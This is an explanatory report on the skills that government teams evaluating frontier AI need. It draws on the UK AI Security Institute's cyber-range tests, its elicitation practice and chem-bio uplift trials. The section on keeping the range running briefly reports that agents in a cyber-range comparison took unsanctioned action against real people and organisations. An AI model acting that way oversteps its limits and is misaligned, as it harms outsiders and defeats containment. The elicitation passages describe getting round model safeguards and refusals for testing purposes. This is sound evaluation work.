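# Competencies needed to staff government teams that evaluate frontier AI

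## What government AI evaluators do, and what a competency framework is

Government AI evaluators are public employees who test frontier AI for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators report their findings to ministers, regulators and the companies that built the systems.

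Evaluating frontier AI requires skills that are seldom found together in a government department: machine learning, hacking, laboratory biology, experimental design, and writing short briefings for ministers. A competency framework is an organised list of the skills an employer wants from its staff, and governments often use one to hire, train and assess people. Whether the existing frameworks suit evaluators depends on what evaluators do.

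### Why governments began to test models

The UK says it was the first country to set up a government AI evaluator. In April 2023, the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million in funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute, also AISI, in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

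The same paper makes several arguments for testing by the state. Developers already tested their own models, but to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Ministers also need to understand the technology to regulate it well. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard, and states guard that knowledge. A private auditor could verify developers' results, so the argument for government in particular seems to rest on the need for secret knowledge. That need also affects hiring, because some evaluators must pass security vetting, the checks a government runs on a person before showing them classified or sensitive material.

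According to its founding paper, AISI is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an arrangement that depends on developers' goodwill, and counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

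AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department that tests leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, and assessments of adversaries' systems,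 according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluates general-purpose models as part of enforcing the EU's AI Act, so the law requires companies to deal with it.

### The stages of an evaluation

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, is the fullest public account of the work. The work falls into eight stages, though AISI does not number them: choosing the risk question, writing a threat model, building the task, eliciting the model's ability, running and scoring, interpreting, reporting, and revising.

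AISI chooses risks with the greatest potential for harm, and prefers those where government has special expertise and nobody else is already doing the work. In its first year, it covered misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* has since made criminal misuse and human influence separate domains. To choose which models to test, the team has treated the computing power used in training as a rough guide to capability, while admitting that this could miss some dangerous systems.

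A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. It shapes the rest of the evaluation. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts have to resemble what such a person would type, and AISI suggests taking them from recordings of inexperienced people using AI. For autonomous systems, its staff use fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that starts from an accident and works back through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. They then split a dangerous ability into smaller ones and test each. For a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, this produced 50 tasks.

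Building the task means picking a format, and the formats differ greatly in cost.

- Question sets are cheap and quick to run, but they do not mirror how people really use a model.
- Agent tasks test a model set up as an agent, which means that it takes many steps and uses tools to finish a job. AISI often hides a piece of text (a "flag") in a target computer and checks whether the agent finds it. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network for practising attacks and defences.
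- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help out of it. It gives deeper insight, but experts usually try each scenario only once.
- A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. AISI finds these slow and demanding to design, and too expensive for every domain.

AISI designed a tiered testing scheme to limit costs. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of more manual work, and a very worrying one triggers several weeks of full red teaming, possibly with an uplift study. When AISI published the scheme, it described it as an ideal it had not yet reached.

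A realistic test of weapon-making would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use a harmless substitute and need domain experts to confirm that it reflects the real task. They also need questions that do not appear in any model's training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 expert-curated chemistry questions withheld from models for this reason.

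Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed for a determined attacker, so evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further, get round its safeguards, and give it software tools. AISI asks developers for a version without the usual safety training, since refusals would hide what the model can do. But evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

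Scoring is easy when the agent either finds the flag or does not. For open-ended answers, AISI uses a second language model to mark them against a guide that domain experts write, and compares its marks with those of human experts. If a model completes only six of ten steps, it fails the task, but partial credit shows the team how close it came.

Evaluators interpret a score by comparing it with a baseline (other models, or people with a stated level of skill) and working out what the test left out. In late 2026 two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened cyber range in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI devoted much of its report to caveats. The range had no human defenders, for instance, and someone had to find a misconfigured router and recognise that it had given the models a better starting position than AISI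 intended.

Developers often give evaluators little time before a release, so AISI designs its experiments, drafts the report and has both reviewed before it receives the model. It compares this practice to preregistration in science. AISI shared its cyber-range findings with the Prime Minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute's two directors also addressed him in an open letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Evaluators do not always publish their work, and the decision is not always theirs. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in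 La Nación.

Then the team revises the test, because a test that every new model passes can no longer tell those models apart.

The demands below are inferences from this work. AISI describes the tasks in detail and says much less about the people.

| Stage | What it demands of people |
|---|---|
| Choose the risk question | Judgement about which harms are severe and which ones government is well placed to study |
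| Write a threat model | Knowledge of real attackers, some of it secret, and the patience to break a harm into steps |
| Build the task | Software engineering, with a domain expert at hand to say whether the task resembles the real thing |
| Elicit the model's ability | Long hands-on practice with models, and stubbornness |
| Run and score | Reliable technical operations, statistics, and care in writing marking guides |
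| Interpret | The habit of looking for reasons why a result might mislead, in either direction |
| Report | Clear writing for non-specialists, and discretion |
| Revise | Willingness to drop a test that took months to build |

### Competencies and frameworks

Under the US Department of Labor's definition, a competency is a group of connected skills, abilities and knowledge that meets four conditions. It must matter to much of a person's work, correlate with how well they do that work, be measurable against accepted standards, and improve with training. *Building Foresight Capacity* (Hines, Gary and colleagues, 2017) explains that the Association of Professional Futurists adopted this definition for its own competency model.

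Elicitation is a good test case for the definition. It is a major part of an evaluator's job, and an assessor could measure it by giving two people the same model, task and budget and seeing who gets more out of the model. Training presumably improves it. Skill at elicitation also plausibly correlates with job performance, but someone would have to show that.

Hines and colleagues acknowledge that the literature has no uniform definition of competency. They distinguish a "competence", which is enough to complete the task, from a "competency", which lifts a person above the average. The Labor Department's wording does not make this distinction.

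A competency framework, often called a competency model, lists the competencies needed for a role, an occupation or a whole field. The Labor Department arranges the competencies in its model as a pyramid of nine tiers. The bottom three cover personal effectiveness, academic skills and general workplace skills. The fourth covers the core technical skills of a field, the fifth covers skills specific to sectors within it, and the remaining four cover particular jobs. The bottom tiers would describe a good tax inspector about as well as a good AI evaluator. Threat modelling and elicitation belong in the higher tiers, and someone who knows the work has to write those entries.

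Frameworks usually add proficiency levels, which describe how well a person has mastered a competency, ideally through behaviour an assessor can observe. In task building, for example, a junior evaluator might run an existing test without supervision, a more experienced one might design a new test from a threat model, and a senior one might spot that a colleague's test measures the wrong thing.

An employer needs a job analysis to find out which competencies belong in the framework. This is a study of a post's actual tasks to establish what they require. The eight stages above provide a starting point, but a proper analysis would also involve observing evaluators at work, asking them where projects go wrong, and checking which skills distinguish good evaluators from adequate ones. Without that step, a framework can easily become a list of uncontroversial virtues that nobody can test.

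Hines and colleagues think competency models can be used with more confidence to help people see what they still need to learn than to recruit them or measure their performance. Governments building evaluation teams, however, mostly need help with recruitment.

### One person's competency and a team's capability

The definitions so far concern individuals. A team's capability is what its members can deliver together, which cannot be inferred from a list of their individual skills. For example, AISI's "expert probing" of cyber abilities uses mixed teams of cyber specialists and AI specialists. Neither group needs to master the other's field, but the two must be able to work together, and that is hard to capture in a framework that assesses people one at a time.

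A team can also borrow skills from outside. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI with its hardened range, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Besides skills, a team needs models from developers, computing power, secure systems, and enough time before a release. Even excellent evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without access to it.

### Looking ahead: four different activities

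Evaluators have to build their tests before the models they will test arrive. Four terms for this kind of work are often confused.

Foresight means studying several possible futures in a structured way to improve decisions made now. AISI depends on voluntary access, so its staff might work through a future in which the leading developers withdraw that access, and decide this year which tests they could still run without it.

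Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change that may matter later. Openly downloadable models are worth watching, for example, because developers cannot withdraw them once they are released. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Forecasting means giving dated, checkable estimates or probabilities. AI forecasts often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A forecaster might give a 70% probability that by the end of 2027 some model will complete half of a fixed set of software tasks that each take a skilled person a week. On 1 January 2028, the outcome can be used to help assess the forecaster's accuracy and calibration.

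Adaptation means changing tests, methods and staff roles as systems and evidence change. TRT Haber reports that AISI planned to use its hardened cyber range for several months, but models beat it the first time the institute tested them. The institute now needs a harder range, and perhaps different people to build it.

Noticing odd signals early and quantifying them take different skills, and someone good at the first may be poor at the second. Neither skill guarantees the authority to scrap a test and start again.

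### What vacancy notices can and cannot show

Most public evidence about the skills of government evaluators comes from vacancy notices and official documents. A vacancy notice is decent evidence of what an agency thinks a post requires, though some requirements may instead reflect the template, the pay band or the last person in the post. The notice does not show who got the job, whether that person had all the listed skills, or whether those skills led to better evaluations.

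In the Labor Department's terms, a notice can suggest that a skill affects a major part of the job but cannot show that the skill correlates with performance.

An institute's overall results don't show how much its staff's skills mattered either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Both may well be true, and the first probably helped with the second, but the institute's access, its money, and how easy the vulnerabilities were to find may have contributed too. Better evidence would come from giving several teams with different mixes of skills the same model and the same two weeks, and comparing what each found and missed.

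## Testing cyber capability: the UK institute's simulated network attack

Without such a comparison, the best evidence about which people an evaluation needs comes from evaluators who have described their own work in some detail. AISI has done this for "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and has published results on it for more than a dozen models.

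Most of AISI's earlier cyber tests were flag-finding tasks, and by April 2026 the hardest of them were becoming too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even the expert-level tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

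The simulated network has four sections and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to explore, find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

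AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the simulated attack, but this figure is uncertain. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and used expert estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest.

### Building a believable network

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) gave several reasons for a government institute to build its own cyber range instead of buying one. Most commercial ranges are built to train people. They tend to demonstrate one vulnerability at a time and offer few wrong turns, while a real attacker spends hours on tedious exploration that often leads nowhere. Ghanem suspects that AI agents get stuck during this exploration, so a range without it would leave out the part most worth measuring.

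Software can generate ranges automatically, but making them coherent is hard to do this way. On a real network, a document on one machine may reveal the layout of another part of the network. Somebody has to plan such clues with the whole network in mind.

Building the simulated network therefore requires security specialists who have seen many real corporate networks and know what administrators carelessly leave on them. Without these specialists, a team is likely to build a network in which everything the model finds helps it complete the attack. A model could do very well on such a test and still be poor at attacking real companies.

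Such people are scarce. Ghanem says this is because they are busy defending real systems, which he thinks is probably a good thing. A government that outbids a hospital or a bank for a range builder therefore weakens that organisation's defences to improve its own tests.

### Keeping the range running

A flag-finding task usually runs in a handful of containers (lightweight packages of software) that can all connect to one another. A company network also has Windows machines, and firewalls between its sections. Ghanem's team ran many virtual machines (simulated computers) on powerful servers because this gave them close control over how the machines connect.

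Software engineers have to make the whole test work the same way every time. If files from the fourth attempt are still there when the fifth begins, the fifth is not a fair trial. The engineers also have to contain the agents. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a comparison of two cyber ranges had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

When a run crashes, it takes an engineer to tell whether the model caused the crash. On Zero Energy, the hardened range that AISI built later, an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. AISI reported success in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Excluding the interrupted run is right if the fault had nothing to do with the model, as AISI says was the case. If an agent's own actions bring the network down, the run should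 count as a failure.

### Elicitation in practice

The range tests a model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. For The Last Ones, AISI used a simple scaffold in which the model reasons about what to do, runs a command, reads the output and repeats. The model has a standard set of security tools. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold condenses the older parts.

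Machine-learning researchers decide how far to push this arrangement, and one of their main choices is the token budget. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and a model with a larger budget can explore more and recover from more mistakes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The "3 of 10" result therefore applies to a particular budget and scaffold, and an attacker with more money or patience might do better.

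The token budget also affects which comparisons are fair. AISI ran the older models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so the published results don't show how they would have done with ten times as many. A full-length run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek got much less far on average, but comparing the models at equal token budgets can't show whether 70 attempts with DeepSeek would be as useful to an attacker as one with Opus.

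Elicitation sometimes requires only persistence. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's shorter cyber tasks, and the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. A careless team would have recorded each refusal as a lack of ability and told a minister that the model couldn't do those tasks.

Pushing a model as hard as possible can make progress harder to measure, though. On its shorter tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this understates what models can do, because without the cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Tracking progress over the years calls for fixed settings, while assessing the current threat calls for the best settings available, so an elicitation researcher has to know which of these the team is doing and say so in the report.

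AISI's research agenda describes a specialist group, Capabilities Post-Training, that develops elicitation methods and adapts them to each new model before its release.

### The results

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

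In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. About a week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had put GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, citing AISI. A difference of one attempt hardly matters statistically, but somebody on the team ought to be able to explain it.

| Model | AISI's report | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
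|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

By July, the range could measure little further improvement. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the simulation. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the range that two newer OpenAI models solved, so leading on one range doesn't guarantee any success on another.

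### What ten attempts can establish

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each result is a sample from the many attempts AISI might have run. A confidence interval shows which true success rates fit the sample reasonably well. If the experiment were repeated many times, a 95% interval should contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The simplest method, taught in most introductory courses, works badly for samples this small. For Opus 4.6, with no successes in ten, it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if ten failures had proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this. With observed success rate p, number of attempts n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

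centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, the centre is 0.572 and the half-width is 0.260, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

The two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Each is based on only ten attempts and is about 50 percentage points wide, so even a doubling of the observed rate leaves a large overlap. A true rate of 45%, for instance, would be consistent with both results.

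Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so a statistician would test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows that a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if both versions were equally good. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

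AISI would need about 42 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. At the $85 it paid for a full Opus 4.6 run, the 84 attempts for two versions would cost around $7,000, which is not much for a government. The time before a release and the number of copies of the range that the engineers can keep running are probably tighter limits. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

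Comparing steps completed (22 against 16) gives more information than comparing finished attempts (three against none). But ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent observations, because an agent that gets stuck at step 11 never tries step 12. An evaluator who treated them as independent would report uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

These intervals all describe one network, so they account for chance variation between attempts but not for how the model would do on a different network with different weaknesses. More attempts on the same network would not fix this. In May AISI had only two ranges, and gave this as its reason for not using them to estimate time horizons. Its researchers have worked on hierarchical models, which use results from related tasks and AI models to improve estimates from sparse data, but even these need more than two networks to estimate how much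 networks differ.

A small sample is sometimes enough to show that two models differ in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, the chance of such a clean split between two equally able models would be 1 in 455.

### Reading the transcripts

An agent leaves a transcript of its commands, their output and its reasoning. When the budget is 100 million tokens, nobody can read the whole transcript, so AISI uses software to help. Ghanem described automatic graders that summarise where agents get stuck, which is useful across hundreds of runs. AISI has since released two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect. With Transect, evaluators can check their interpretation against the original transcript.

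AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, shows why someone needs to check where a model got stuck. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The failure was therefore weak evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

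GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the step counts do not show whether the model lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to carry a long plan through. Better scaffolding might fix the second problem but do little for the first, so the distinction matters for predicting what comes next. A good transcript reader needs enough security knowledge to recognise when the agent abandoned a promising attack, and enough experience with models to recognise when it lost track of what it was doing.

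### What to tell a minister

The tempting headline in May was that Mythos Preview had doubled its success rate in a month. The observed rate did double. Whether the underlying rate did is unknown, for the reasons above. A careful note might read:

> Mythos Preview can complete our simulated attack on a small, undefended company network without human help. It did so in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version did so in six of ten in May. With only ten attempts per version, this test alone can't establish that the newer version is more reliable. We have not tested either version against a network with people defending it.

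The first sentence is the strongest, because a single genuine success proves that a model can do something. The comparison is much weaker. Still, AISI's statement that the newer checkpoint had produced stronger cyber results seems fair, since that checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

Whoever writes the note should also know what the minister has to decide. Rates of 30% and 60% lead to the same decision on whether to tell companies to update their software promptly. The width of the intervals matters a great deal, however, if the minister needs to know which of two developers has the more dangerous model, and GPT-5.5's 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos is not enough to tell. A writer who doesn't understand the statistics will probably either leave out the uncertainty or give the minister too much detail about it.

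### A network with nobody defending it

AISI's range, The Last Ones, had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize actions that would trigger a security alert, so a failed attempt had no consequences for the agent. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the first failure may set off an alarm that prevents a second attempt.

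The agent also began inside the network, and AISI had planted weaknesses for it to find. In April the institute drew a suitably narrow conclusion, that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Zero Energy removed some of these limitations. It had stronger controls and no planted route, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Its machines had automated protection, but there were still no human defenders. It took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

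Another of its limitations was that AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly with nested virtualisation, Help Net Security reports. Ghanem's team had chosen to nest virtual machines so that it could build realistic networks. An engineering decision made for realism can therefore remove a real defence, and spotting this takes someone who understands both the servers and Windows security.

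Real networks are not always harder to attack than simulated ones, because many companies run old software and have poor security habits. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. He warned, however, that the test had not shown that a model could evade a capable security team.

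Judging that gap takes expertise that an evaluation team may not have. A team made up only of machine-learning researchers could run the range well and still have little idea what the result meant for a hospital. People who respond to real break-ins could use the logs to estimate when a competent defender would have noticed the attack. Professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, know how messy live networks are. Intelligence analysts know which groups might get hold of such a model and how those groups usually obtain a first foothold, the part that The Last Ones skips. Someone also has to know, as Haigh's agency does, how British companies look after their computers in practice.

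Better tests would rely less on judgement. In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and would also track how AI-assisted attacks perform in authorised tests of real systems. For the next version of Zero Energy, it plans separate starting points inside and outside the network, to measure how models get in as well as what they do afterwards.

### Whom AISI recruits for this work

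The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST) builds and runs these evaluations. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for people who fit no current vacancy on the team, asks for cyber security experts and software engineers at all levels. It describes the daily work as building evaluations such as cyber ranges, testing models before release, checking unusual model behaviour, and answering urgent research questions.

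That call doesn't give detailed requirements. The closest guide to them is AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job notice for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests remain trustworthy as models become harder to understand. The cyber team may divide its work differently.

In the Model Transparency team, research scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up. AISI wants them to have experience working with language models and to be able to write research code and find flaws in other people's safety claims. Research engineers build the systems that make experiments possible and fast. They need to be able to write production-quality Python, have worked with language models at scale, and understand what scientists need. AISI asks applicants which role they lean towards and welcomes people in between.

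On a cyber range, a scientist might decide that the newer checkpoint needs 42 attempts, and an engineer would make sure each one starts from an identical network. This division of work is useful as long as it isn't strict, because deciding whether a crashed run counts takes both of them. AISI also expects people in both roles to supervise AI agents and check their work, a need that isn't apparent from the range work alone.

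| Skill the range requires | CAST's open call | Model Transparency notice |
|---|---|---|
| Designing realistic networks | Cyber security experts, with range building as an example of the work | Absent |
| Running tests reliably | Software engineers | Central to the engineer role |
| Elicitation | Implied by testing models before release | Experience of evaluating, fine-tuning or building scaffolds around models |
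| Statistics | Not mentioned | "Rigorous analyses", with no statistical training specified |
| Reading transcripts | Checking unusual model behaviour, such as cheating | Related skills in auditing models and criticising claims |
| Briefing officials | Not mentioned as a task | Writing required of scientists, with advice to officials as possible extra work |
| Judging real defences | Working with the NCSC and other partners | Absent |

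Security and engineering match well, but statistics is the clearest gap in both notices. AISI does have statistical expertise elsewhere. According to its research agenda, a separate group called Science of Evaluations checks the institute's claims and analytical methods. This is a sensible way to share a scarce skill, and it gives the cyber team a critic who didn't build the range. However, it works only if the statistician is involved before the team decides how many attempts to run, which was ten in this case.

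## Testing chemical and biological capability: expert judgement and laboratory trials

Software can check whether an attack worked on AISI's cyber ranges, but most biology has no such check. If a model explains why an experiment failed, someone has to repeat the experiment, or an experienced biologist has to read the explanation, to find out whether it is right. Joe Torres, who helped run a large laboratory trial of AI assistance, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

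A machine-learning researcher who knows no biology could ask a model a thousand questions and count the answers that match the experts' marking guide, but would struggle to judge whether a high score means the model could help with laboratory work.

### Who works on AISI's Chem-Bio team

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job notice that closed on 6 September 2026, lists the team's professions as machine-learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and generalists. An undated AISI notice gives the team's size as around 20 people, which may be out of date, and also mentions chemists. Their absence from the 2026 list is odd for a team that covers chemistry, though they may be counted under another heading.

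The person in this post tests specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins or predict their shapes. Applicants need deep, hands-on experience with such models, the ability to train, adapt or evaluate them in Python, and enough knowledge of computational biology to judge whether an evaluation is scientifically valid. AISI also wants people who can design an experiment around a question fixed in advance, choose baselines and controls, and notice when someone is reading too much or too little into a result.

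Suppose a model designs a protein that scores well in a simulation. A baseline would show how well an older method scores on the same problem. A control might be a deliberately useless design, which should score badly. If it also scores well, the simulation is measuring the wrong thing. The team needs a biologist to choose the baseline and control, though a good programmer could run the simulations.

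The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a virologist at the same time. The main requirement in *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* is a doctorate or equivalent experience in virology, microbiology or a related field. The virologist picks out answers that are "merely plausible-sounding", helps write scoring guides, and works out how a test could raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The virologist need not be a machine-learning researcher but must know enough to argue with one. Hiring both specialists seems more realistic than looking for one person who excels at both jobs.

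### High scores on question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the US non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices seem to have scored only about half as high as the AI could have alone, although some of the models tested alone may be newer than the ones the novices used.

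*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a human uplift study done entirely on computers. AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but its confidence interval is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it. That is still a large effect, but it would be wrong to tell a minister that accuracy quadrupled. On one of the longer written tests, in virology, the AI group did no better than the control group.

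### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to a real laboratory. Active Site, a US non-profit, ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

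The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. Participants received goals and a list of supplies, but no instructions.

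The primary endpoint, the main outcome researchers choose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

### What nine completions can show

If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 completions for a statistically significant result.

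The trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to finish. A power calculation estimates how many participants a trial needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, a 5% risk of a false alarm (testing for improvement only) and a 90% chance of detection, the number per group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

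Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they calculated. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Detecting a doubling of that rate would have taken about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as they recruited.

The trial does rule out some large effects. For 4 successes out of 77, the Wilson method used for the cyber results gives an interval of about 2% to 13%, so a true success rate of 40% for novices with AI is not credible under the trial's conditions. It is fair to conclude that mid-2025 AI did not enable a large share of novices to finish, but not that AI does not help novices.

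Because so few people finished, the researchers added a Bayesian analysis that pooled all five tasks, so that the plentiful results on growing cells could help estimate the effect on tasks that hardly anyone completed. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is roughly an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate applies to a single task, not the whole sequence, and assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another.

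The strongest sign that AI helped came from growing cells, where 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059). The difference becomes significant (P = 0.025) if the analysis leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. But random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison once analysts exclude people for what they did after being assigned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and both P values are well above it.

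The share of participants who reached each step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, which seems fair for the intermediate steps but not for the primary endpoint.

### The staff a trial needs

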